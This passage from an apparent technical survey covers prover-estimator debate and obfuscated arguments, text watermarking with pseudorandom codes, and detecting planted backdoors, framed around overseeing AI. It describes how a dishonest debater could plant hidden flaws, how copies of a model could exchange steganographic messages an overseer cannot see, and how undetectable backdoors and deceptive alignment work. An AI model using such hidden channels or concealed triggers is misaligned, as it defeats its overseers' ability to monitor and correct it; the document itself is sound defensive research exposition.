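Even when Bob can't find the flaw, he can say how likely each step is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol that asks him for nothing more. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
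2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the current claim into q subclaims whose answers determine whether it is true.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted program draws a combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the current claim true (1) or false (0). Alice wins the difference between this result and Bob's earlier estimate if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
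5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

Bob says that exactly one of the four logical steps in the table above is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This fits his view that F is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. He therefore gives each logical step a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low, she wins 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 75% is too high. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

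Bob must therefore know what Alice knows, which the theorem ensures by letting him run Alice's algorithm as often as he needs. Irving said that the protocol suits two copies of the same model, where Bob can also see Alice's reasoning. He expects that a stronger or very different Alice could win with false arguments. The protocol handles flaws that neither debater can find, but not a flaw that Alice has planted and can hide from Bob.

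### The stability condition

Bob can abuse his freedom to be unsure. Suppose Alice is honest and her claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He has rejected her claim completely, yet he gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. Alice gains very little by exposing an error that small.

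Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, z′ a set of random answers, and M the rule that combines the answers into a verdict on the main claim. The argument is ρ-stable at this point if, for every ε above zero,

$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

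If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. When all 100 subclaims are necessary, ρ is 100.

A majority can be much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies find that a drug works, and 66 of them do. The claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so errors that always overturn it must affect each of the 66 with an average probability of about 26%. This makes ρ about 3.9. If only 50 studies had found that the drug works, a single error would be enough and ρ would be 50.

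The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and a revision they co-wrote in July 2026 corrects it.

The corrected theorem has two parts. The first applies when Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and her argument is ρ-stable throughout. She then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by telling the truth, however powerful Bob is. If Bob lies, she follows his largest error from one round to the next until he contradicts himself or the human judge contradicts him. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her final win outweighs her earlier losses.

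The other part limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For each strategy she might use, some Bob keeps her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is as small as we like, though Bob needs more computing power for smaller values. This part does not require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she may lose, but she can't profit from false ones. Developers who want to train models this way should update Bob several times for each update to Alice, because the guarantee assumes that he has adapted to her current strategy.

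### What the estimator costs

Bob's size grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^{2}}{\eta^{2}},$$

where n is the length of the question. With ten subclaims per round, the factor 2^(3q) is already about a billion, and with all 99 studies in one round it would be 2²⁹⁷. The bound is useful only if Alice splits each claim into a handful of subclaims. η must also be smaller than the reward for honesty. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that reward is 1/4,096, and 1/η² is more than 16 million.

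It is also unclear how to find this Bob. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Each step finds a test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can tell his probabilities from the truth, and adjusts them to defeat that test. This repeats until no such test is left. It takes only a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob is fairly small. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which take exponential time to compute. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable, and asks researchers to prove this or find natural assumptions that would allow a faster method.

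AISI lists several other drawbacks and open problems, though its list refers to the 2025 version. Bob needs more computing power than Alice. Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. The protocol also lacks the counterarguments and cross-examination of earlier debates. Most real computations have at least one unstable point. For instance, if an AI begins by interpreting a vague request, a mistake there can make everything that follows wrong.

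*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that an honest debater can use redundancy to make an argument stable, by combining enough independent pieces of evidence with a majority-vote method that John von Neumann devised for error correction. But it is hard to know whether evidence is independent, and ten studies that use the same faulty data are worth no more than one. AISI warns that an AI could make a judge overconfident with evidence that only looks independent, and that human judges tend to share biases.

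### A simpler protocol for the same problems

Li and colleagues later designed a protocol that works for exactly the same class of stable problems but doesn't need probability estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

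Bob gives each subclaim a weight and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the ρ of the stability condition. For the drug studies, Bob gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 studies that Alice says are positive, so the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. If her conclusion is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%.

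Bob can do this without knowing whether any subclaim is true. He does not have to find the flaw, because a stable argument for a false conclusion has errors in so many places that a random choice will often land on one.

Over d levels, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose the debate about the drug has three levels, each with 99 subclaims and ρ equal to 4, so that the full argument has 970,299 final claims. A single debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/64, so the chance that 300 debates, each with one human judgment, all miss it is less than 1%. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

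The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question, while prover-estimator debate only has to work on average and can fail on some questions. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Bob's strategy is explicit, so finding it doesn't require an exponential-time algorithm.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do much better with stable problems. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, Bob and the judge must together look up about ρ^d answers to tell true from false reliably. They need this many even if Bob is honest and both can see the whole argument. The proof does not depend on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, so the limit applies in all five worlds.

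### What remains for unstable arguments

When every step of an argument has to be correct, these protocols are no more efficient than having the overseer check them all. Suppose a proof has 2²⁰ steps and Alice halves it 20 times. Both halves must be correct at each split, so ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 2²⁰, the number of steps in the proof.

Barnes admired the 2025 protocol but said it does not solve the examples from her and Christiano's debates. She sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short and stable argument. Someone might also design a protocol that detects when the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol would accept a proof that a primality test works, because mathematicians can quickly judge each lemma, but would not accept Alice's claims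 about the factors of RSA-2048.

Some unstable arguments do not need such a protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. Doubly-efficient debate also works for unstable arguments, as long as the debaters can write out every step. The difficult cases are arguments that are too long to write out, depend on human judgment, and fail if a single step is wrong.

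How often such cases arise matters for anyone who wants to use debate to show that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might do this for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

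The developer must show, among other things, that the debate game rewards correct answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation that follows every possible line of argument and has simulated human judges rule on each. This would take far too much computing power to run, but it would reach the false step in any obfuscated argument. The safety case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and their sketch of the case relies on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, for that proof.

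The argument must also show that the small remaining differences don't turn true answers into false ones, which is the stability condition. Buhl and colleagues left the box for evidence blank here because they did not know how to support the claim. They point out that prover-estimator debate gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability makes the system less useful but not unsafe. The theorems of 2026 strengthen the first part of the argument but don't provide the missing evidence, which would have to show how many real research questions have stable arguments. A researcher's sense of which experiment to try next, for example, may be hard to defend step by step at all.

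### Obfuscated arguments in the five worlds

The guarantees for stable arguments do not depend on any hardness assumption, so they hold in every world. The worlds differ in what a dishonest debater can do with unstable arguments.

In Algorithmica, Bob can find the flaw whenever a program can check the steps. He could factor RSA-2048, for example. If a person has to check the steps, Bob can instead search for a step that an AI predicts people would reject, and the search is as reliable as the predictions.

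In Heuristica, Bob can find most of the flaws in arguments from an Alice with similar computing power, as long as he can adapt to how she produces them. An Alice with far more power could search for the rare arguments that defeat him.

In Pessiland, if the inference above is right, Alice can easily produce false arguments whose flaws neither debater can find. An overseer there should accept only stable arguments, or arguments short enough to check in full.

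In Minicrypt, Cryptomania and Obfustopia, Alice can also plant a flaw and remember where it is. If Bob is a copy of Alice and can see her reasoning, he can point out the flaw. If she can hide her random choices from him, prover-estimator debate loses its guarantee, because she can tell which of his estimates are wrong. The protocol of Li and colleagues still works, because Bob picks subclaims at random and a stable argument leaves Alice too few places to hide the errors she needs.

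## Watermarks in AI-generated text

One-way functions let a dishonest debater plant a flaw in an argument and remember where it is. An overseer can similarly use them to plant a watermark that nobody else can find in an AI's text. The watermark can show a teacher that a model wrote an essay, or help a developer keep AI text out of the next model's training data.

Without a watermark, people have to judge from the writing itself whether a model produced it. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) points out that this gets harder as models write more like people. Wrong judgments have led to false accusations against students, and they are more common when the writer is not a native English speaker.

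A good watermark should have four properties:

- Anyone with the secret key can detect it efficiently.
- Text written without the key almost never sets off a false alarm.
- It does not make the text worse.
- It survives edits, such as replaced or deleted words.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an ordinary program called the sampler uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Watermarking changes only the sampler, so an overseer who runs the sampler can watermark the text without the AI's cooperation.

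### Favouring certain words

The simplest watermark needs no hardness assumption. The overseer secretly picks a set of tokens that together make up half of ordinary text and has the sampler favour them. If their share rises to 60%, a text of 1,000 tokens contains about 600 of them instead of 500, while chance rarely moves the count by more than 50. The key is a list with one bit for each token in the vocabulary, or about 12.5 kilobytes for GPT-4's 100,277 tokens. Christ and colleagues say that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues used essentially this idea in 2023 in the first watermark for large language models with any formal guarantees.

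The drawback is that half of the vocabulary becomes noticeably more common. Anyone who compares enough of the model's output with ordinary text can detect this without the key, and the skew may make the text worse in ways that are hard to predict.

### Undetectable watermarks

Christ and colleagues therefore ask for a watermark that users cannot notice. A test D can send prompts to two systems. The first is the ordinary model, and the second is either the same model or its watermarked version, Wat, with a random key sk. D may choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient D, every constant c and all large enough λ,

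$$\Big|\Pr\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Model}}=1\big]-\Pr_{sk}\big[D^{\text{Model},\,\text{Wat}_{sk}}=1\big]\Big|<\frac{1}{\lambda^{c}}.$$

Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. The definition also ensures that watermarking does not noticeably lower the quality of the text by any efficient measure. If such a measure gave watermarked text lower scores, D could use it to tell the two systems apart.

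### A worked example

A simple example is a model that can write only "ha" and "ho". Its sampler normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each token and writes "ha" if the number is no larger than the probability of "ha". To watermark the text, the overseer draws these numbers in advance and keeps them as the key.

Suppose the secret numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The model gives "ha" a 50% chance of being the first token, and since 0.2 is below 0.5, the sampler writes "ha". The model then gives "ha" a 70% chance of coming next, but 0.9 is above 0.7, so the sampler writes "ho". To a user who does not know the numbers, each token appears with its usual probability, because a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7 exactly 70% of the time.

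The detector has the text and the secret numbers but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It gives each token the score

$$s=\begin{cases}\ln(1/u) & \text{for "ha"}\\ \ln\big(1/(1-u)\big) & \text{for "ho"}\end{cases}$$

where u is the secret number for that position. "Ha ho" scores ln 5 + ln 10, or about 3.9. If a person had written "ho ha", the score would have been only about 0.3.

Two tokens prove nothing, but the totals separate as the text gets longer. A person's text scores 1 per token on average, whatever it says, because the secret numbers have nothing to do with it. If p is the probability of "ha", a watermarked token scores on average

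$$1+\ln 2\cdot H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

H(p) is the entropy of the choice, the average number of random bits needed to make it.

| Probability of "ha" | Entropy in bits | Mean score per watermarked token | Expected excess after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.69 | 693 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1.61 | 611 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.06 | 56 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total for 1,000 tokens of ordinary text has a standard deviation of about 32, so an excess of 611 is unmistakable, but an excess of 56 could easily be chance.

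Real models have larger vocabularies, but the method still works because the sampler can pick each token through a series of yes-or-no choices (17 for GPT-4).

### Why some text cannot carry a mark

If a prompt has only one possible answer, the sampler cannot mark the answer without changing it. An AI asked for the smaller prime factor of 8,633 has to write 89, with or without a watermark.

Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme watermarks answers that take only t random bits to produce, a user can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. An answer that takes 10 bits has a probability of about one in 1,000. A user who sends the same prompt many thousands of times can measure how often that answer comes up and notice if the watermark has changed its frequency.

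A watermark's guarantee depends on how many random bits went into the particular text, not on the average entropy of the model's answers. A model that replies with a single fixed word 99% of the time and with a very long random string otherwise has high average entropy, but 99% of its answers can't carry a mark. An overseer can therefore expect to mark essays and long reports, but not short verdicts.

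### Where the one-way function enters

The list of secret numbers works for only one answer. If the sampler used 0.2 again for the next answer, "ha" would come first every time its probability was at least 20%. Users would soon notice that answers to the same prompt always began the same way. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) reuses secret numbers anyway. Each answer on its own has exactly the right distribution, but a user can find the repetition by comparing many answers.

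Christ and colleagues compute the numbers with a pseudorandom function instead. This is a function F with a secret key whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from independent random numbers, unless it has the key. Pseudorandom functions exist exactly when one-way functions do. The scheme works as follows:

1. The sampler writes the beginning of the answer with ordinary randomness, until it has used λ random bits. This beginning is called r.
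2. For each later position j, it uses F(r, j) as the secret number.
3. The detector does not know where r ends, so it tries every possible beginning of the text. For each one, it computes the secret numbers and adds up the scores for the remaining tokens.
4. It reports a watermark if any total exceeds the number of remaining tokens, m, by more than λ√m.

The sampler uses the same number for two answers only if they have the same r. If λ is 128, the chance that the next answer repeats an earlier r is below one in 2⁹⁸, even after a billion answers.

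The theorem describes how these quantities grow and is not a guide to practical settings. With λ = 128, it guarantees detection only in texts of more than about 30,000 GPT-4 tokens, even if every token is completely random. The threshold λ√m is 128 standard deviations above the mean, although seven or eight would make false alarms very rare. A developer would choose the threshold separately from the length of the key.

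### Why one-way functions are necessary

Christ and colleagues also show that no watermark of this kind can be undetectable to an inspector with unlimited time, because the inspector can try every key. Suppose keys have 128 bits, the right key flags every watermarked text, and each key flags ordinary text with a probability of one in 1,000. (The inspector can leave out any keys that flag more than this.) The chance that some key flags all of 20 ordinary texts is then at most

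$$\frac{2^{128}}{1000^{20}}\approx 3\times 10^{-22}.$$

If all 20 texts carry the watermark, the right key flags all of them. Watermarked and unwatermarked texts are therefore very different statistically, but searching for the key takes far too long.

Christ and colleagues conclude that "computational assumptions are necessary" but do not say which ones. One necessary assumption is that one-way functions exist. This follows from Goldreich's theorem that one-way functions exist if efficient programs can produce two distributions that differ but that no efficient test can separate. Let X be 20 answers from the ordinary model to one prompt, and let Y be 20 answers from the watermarked model under one random key. (The number of answers grows in proportion to the key length.) Efficient programs produce both, and the search over keys shows that they differ, so the theorem applies if no efficient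 test can separate them.

Undetectable watermarks for an unlimited number of answers are therefore possible exactly when one-way functions exist. This argument applies only when many answers are marked with the same key. An overseer who stores a long list of random numbers and uses each number once can watermark text even if one-way functions don't exist, and nobody without the list can detect the mark, even with unlimited computing power. But the list must be as long as all the text the overseer ever marks, and the detector has to compare each text with the whole list.

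### Codes that tolerate edits

The 2023 scheme guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch of text with enough entropy survives. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) uses pseudorandom codes to build a watermark that tolerates changes throughout the text. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some symbols have changed. The codewords of a pseudorandom code also look random to anyone without the key. These two requirements are in tension because redundancy creates patterns that could distinguish the codewords from random strings.

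For each answer, the sampler generates a new codeword and biases each bit of the text towards the corresponding bit of the codeword. If the model gives "ha" a 70% chance, the sampler always writes "ha" when the codeword bit is 1 and writes it 40% of the time when the bit is 0. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, "ha" still appears 70% of the time. The finished text is a copy of the codeword with errors in 20% of the bits in this example, and the detector treats later edits as further errors.

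The key is a collection of small sets of positions. In every codeword, the bits at the positions in each set add up to an even number, apart from errors. A random string passes each of these parity checks half the time. If each set has ten positions and 10% of the bits are wrong, a codeword passes a check with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+0.8^{10}\big)\approx 0.554.$$

With 10,000 checks, the detector can expect about 5,540 passes instead of 5,000, and the standard deviation is only 50.

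The codewords look random because of an assumption called learning parity with noise. A learner tries to find a secret string s of d bits. It receives random strings X and is told, for each one, whether the number of positions where both s and X have a 1 is odd or even. If these answers were always right, the learner could find s from slightly more than d of them by solving linear equations. But a fixed fraction of the answers, say 10%, are wrong, and the learner doesn't know which. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can then find s. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) reports that the best-known attacks on ordinary computers take exponential time at the sizes cryptographers care about.

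Each bit of a codeword is a noisy answer of this kind about a new random secret, so the assumption implies that the codeword looks random. The strings X are chosen so that the parity checks hold, and under a second assumption, called planted XOR, no efficient algorithm can detect this. Christ and Gunn do not need the second assumption if learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms that take about 2^√d steps, where d is the length of the secret string s. Their watermark survives random substitution of any fixed fraction of the text below 50% and random deletion of any fixed fraction below 100%.

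The parity checks have to be small, because errors would drown out the signal from large ones, but small checks are easier to find. If a codeword has n bits, someone without the key could test every set of about log₂ n positions in roughly n^(log₂ n) steps. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is a large number but far smaller than the roughly 10³⁰¹ needed to try every string of 1,000 bits.

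### Why ordinary cryptography is not enough

If one-way functions exist, there is a simple code that tolerates a small share of errors. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) credits it to Ghentiyala and Guruswami. Each block of the codeword consists of a random string r followed by F(r), where F is a pseudorandom function. The detector looks for one block without errors. If r and F(r) have 128 bits each and 1% of the bits are wrong, about 8% of blocks have no errors. If 10% are wrong, only about one block in 500 billion has none.

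Shorter blocks would survive more often, but the same r would then come up repeatedly, which an observer could notice. The code therefore works only if the error rate falls towards zero as the text gets longer. Garg and colleagues prove that no design that uses standard cryptographic tools as black boxes can avoid this problem, even if it also uses obfuscation.

The proof replaces the cryptographic tools with a random oracle that the encoder and the decoder can both query. The oracle is useful only if both make the same query, but the decoder has to work out its queries from a text with errors. Unless a query comes up for a large share of all possible texts, the errors almost always lead the decoder to make a different one. Only a few queries are that common, so the designer can write their answers into the key and remove the oracle. The resulting code would look random even to an observer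 with unlimited computing power, and no such code exists.

Pseudorandom codes that tolerate a fixed share of errors therefore require a more specific assumption. Döttling, Müller and Rajasree (2025), who proved a similar impossibility result, observe that every known construction depends on a problem about error-correcting codes being hard.

Researchers have since proposed several new problems of this kind. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) takes codewords with a rich algebraic structure, secretly shuffles their positions and symbols, and adds noise. The conjecture is that the result looks random even to algorithms that run for much longer than polynomial time. The code also tolerates insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary. *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi,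 2026) builds a code that tolerates substitutions in almost a sixth of the text. The researchers modified their original idea after finding an efficient way to distinguish its public key from a random one. *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) replaces the parity checks with a different hidden structure, which might allow constructions from learning with errors, an assumption related to lattices.

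Cryptanalysts have begun to test these codes at realistic sizes. *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, 2026) studies a version of the shuffled code. It finds that the conjecture still stands, but that a 300-word answer falls far short of the usual 128-bit security target. Reaching that target against the paper's test would take at least 1,000 words.

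There are also proved limits to robustness, and no watermark can survive every possible change to a text.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

*Ideal Pseudorandom Code, Revisited* (Cao, 2026) calls detection with pseudorandom codes "inherently designated-verifier", meaning that only the holder of the secret key can test a text. An overseer could publish the key of the 2023 scheme without making the text worse for any purpose that doesn't involve the key. Anyone could then test a text, but anyone could also write text that appears to come from the AI.

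Digital signatures avoid this problem because the key that checks a signature cannot produce one. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) uses them to build a watermark. The sampler signs the opening of a text and hides the signature in what follows. To hide one bit, it resamples the next passage until a public hash function maps the passage to that bit, which takes two attempts on average. Anyone can then extract the signature from the text and check it against the opening.

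A watermark that contains a digital signature is detectable by design, and an ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single letter of the signed opening changes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proposes signatures that remain valid after small changes. A secret-key watermark is enough for a laboratory that tests texts itself, while a signature lets outsiders confirm where a text came from without trusting the laboratory.

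### Hidden messages from the AI

An AI could use the same methods against its overseer. Christ and Gunn also apply their codes to steganography, which means hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text. Two copies of a model that share a key could exchange messages this way during a debate, and an overseer without the key could not tell their statements from ordinary ones.

To hide messages in its text, an AI would have to control the choice of words, which the sampler normally makes. A model can do this by making its own pseudorandom choice and giving the chosen token nearly all the probability, so running the sampler doesn't fully protect the overseer. Goldreich's theorem also applies here, so if two models can exchange any number of messages under one key without an efficient observer noticing, one-way functions exist.

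### Which worlds allow watermarks?

In Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, someone who knows how a watermark works can detect it without the key after seeing enough text. The overseer can still watermark text by favouring certain words, or by using a stored list of random numbers only once. Signatures are not secure in these worlds, so anyone could forge a publicly checkable mark. But AIs also cannot keep sending undetectable messages under one short key.

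In Minicrypt, the overseer can undetectably watermark any number of texts that have enough entropy, and can issue signed watermarks that anyone can check. Known schemes that rely on one-way functions alone tolerate only a share of errors that shrinks as the text gets longer.

Cryptomania and Obfustopia do not guarantee more than that, because neither public-key encryption nor obfuscation is known to yield codes that tolerate a fixed share of errors. Such codes exist if learning parity with noise is as hard as Christ and Gunn assume, but then the world must be at least Cryptomania, because their code can be used for public-key encryption. Anyone with the public key can produce codewords, but only the holder of the secret key can distinguish them from random strings. Anyone can therefore send the holder a secret bit, using a codeword for 1 and a random string for 0.

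## Finding or neutralising backdoors in a trained model

Cryptography can hide a backdoor in a model, so that the model behaves normally until it receives the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time on ordinary returns. But its maker, Eve, has built it so that a small change to any fraudulent return, such as writing the address differently, makes the model pass it. Only Eve can work out the right change, and she sells this service to tax evaders.

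In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient user can detect by querying it. A user can still try to recognise inputs that trigger a backdoor, or to use the model in a way that makes any backdoor harmless.

### A game with a random trigger

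*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats recognising triggers as a game between an attacker and a defender (the overseer). Both know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
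3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but agree with f almost everywhere:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*),\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

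Guessing wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could have no chance. Suppose that each function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean function that outputs 1 on the trigger, and a backdoored one that outputs 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function with one randomly placed 1 and an unrelated input, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. The rules prevent this by drawing the trigger after the attacker chooses f but before they choose f*.

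### Predicting the clean answer

A defender with a possibly backdoored model doesn't have the clean function, but the model agrees with it on almost every input. The defender can therefore use the model to label random inputs, learn from those labels what the clean answer should be on the input they received, and compare it with the model's answer.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. F contains every rule that flags the numbers above some cutoff, with at most one exception. The clean rule flags everything above 500. The trigger, drawn at random, is 731, and the attacker makes it an exception, so ε is 1/1,000.

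The defender receives this rule and the number 731, which the rule doesn't flag. They draw 200 random numbers, label them with the rule and estimate the cutoff. If 731 is not among the 200, the labels indicate a cutoff near 500, and the defender predicts that 731 should be flagged. If 731 is among them, its altered label misleads the defender. This happens with probability

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18.$$

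The defender repeats the procedure with 15 separate samples and takes a majority vote. The chance that 731 turns up in most of the samples is about 0.2%. If it doesn't, the vote contradicts the rule's answer, and the defender reports a backdoor. With the clean rule and a random number, the vote would agree with the rule, except perhaps for numbers right next to the cutoff.

The sample size is a compromise, because five numbers would give only a rough idea of the cutoff and 5,000 would almost certainly include the trigger. Rarer triggers are easier to defend against because the defender can learn from larger samples that don't include the trigger.

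The number of examples the defender needs depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number d such that, for some set of d inputs, functions in the class produce all 2ᵈ possible patterns of answers. In the example, d is 3. The rules can produce all eight patterns on any three numbers, but no rule can flag only the two smallest of four numbers, because that would take two exceptions.

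Christiano and colleagues use a known prediction algorithm that errs with probability at most d/m when given m − 1 examples. They set m to about 1/(5ε), so that each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing an altered input. With enough votes, the defender wins with probability at least about 1 − 3d/m, which is 95.5% in the example.

No defender can do much better in general. If the functions can produce every pattern of outputs on some set of d inputs, the attacker can use only those inputs, choose a random pattern for f, and flip f's output on the trigger. The new pattern is as random as the original. The defender's chance of losing is therefore dε, up to constant factors, until it reaches one half.

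This favours a defender with unlimited time. If every function in a class has a description of s bits, the class has at most 2ˢ functions, so its VC dimension is at most s. For a ten-billion-bit model with a trigger that a random input hits with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, dε is at most about 10⁻²⁰. But the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

### When the defender must be efficient

A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. For every distribution of inputs, the algorithm must be able to make both its chance of failing and its result's error rate as small as required. Christiano and colleagues prove that any such class also has an efficient defence against backdoors. The defender votes as before, but uses the efficient learner instead of the slow prediction algorithm. This works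 if ε is small enough for the learner to get the examples it needs.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The defender reports a backdoor if the input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or less than one in a million.

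Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored tree. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits, and the trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. Such inputs have probability at least 2^(−(a + b)), which can't exceed ε, so a + b is at least 60. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 30, so b is above 30 and the defender detects the trigger.

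The defence takes a single evaluation of the decision tree. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples. There is an efficient algorithm for learners who can choose the inputs, as a defender with access to the tree can, but it has to evaluate the tree many times.

However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general programs, where the class F contains all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even when the defender is given the only input on which the backdoored and clean circuits differ.

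Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth, one of many classes between decision trees and general circuits, are efficiently defendable. These circuits cannot be learned efficiently if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard. AISI lists a more general open problem, which is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The known examples are artificial. One is a class of random functions in which any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function to choose.

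### Backdoors that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well when it notices signs of training and badly when they are missing. In their game between an attacker and a defender, the defender's greatest advantage is that the attacker has to cope with a random trigger. The analogy is weakest on this point, because in deceptive alignment the trigger comes out of the training process itself. If the defender learns a replacement model by a similar process, the replacement may behave badly on the same inputs.

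Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for "mechanistic" defences, which look at how a function computes its answer, as the depth check does. These can be hard to design. For example, checking whether any gate in a formula receives an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which, on random inputs, every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight.

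Unlike the defender in the game, an overseer often has the training data and can watch the training, which may make up for obfuscation. In the proof that general circuits are indefensible, the defender could easily recognise the trigger if they had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit.

### Why the defender gains when cryptography fails

In Minicrypt, the defender cannot rely on learning to protect general circuits. As the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, an efficient learner for all circuits could predict the values of a pseudorandom function. Nobody can predict a truly random function, so the learner could tell the two apart, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. The same argument rules out learners that choose their inputs.

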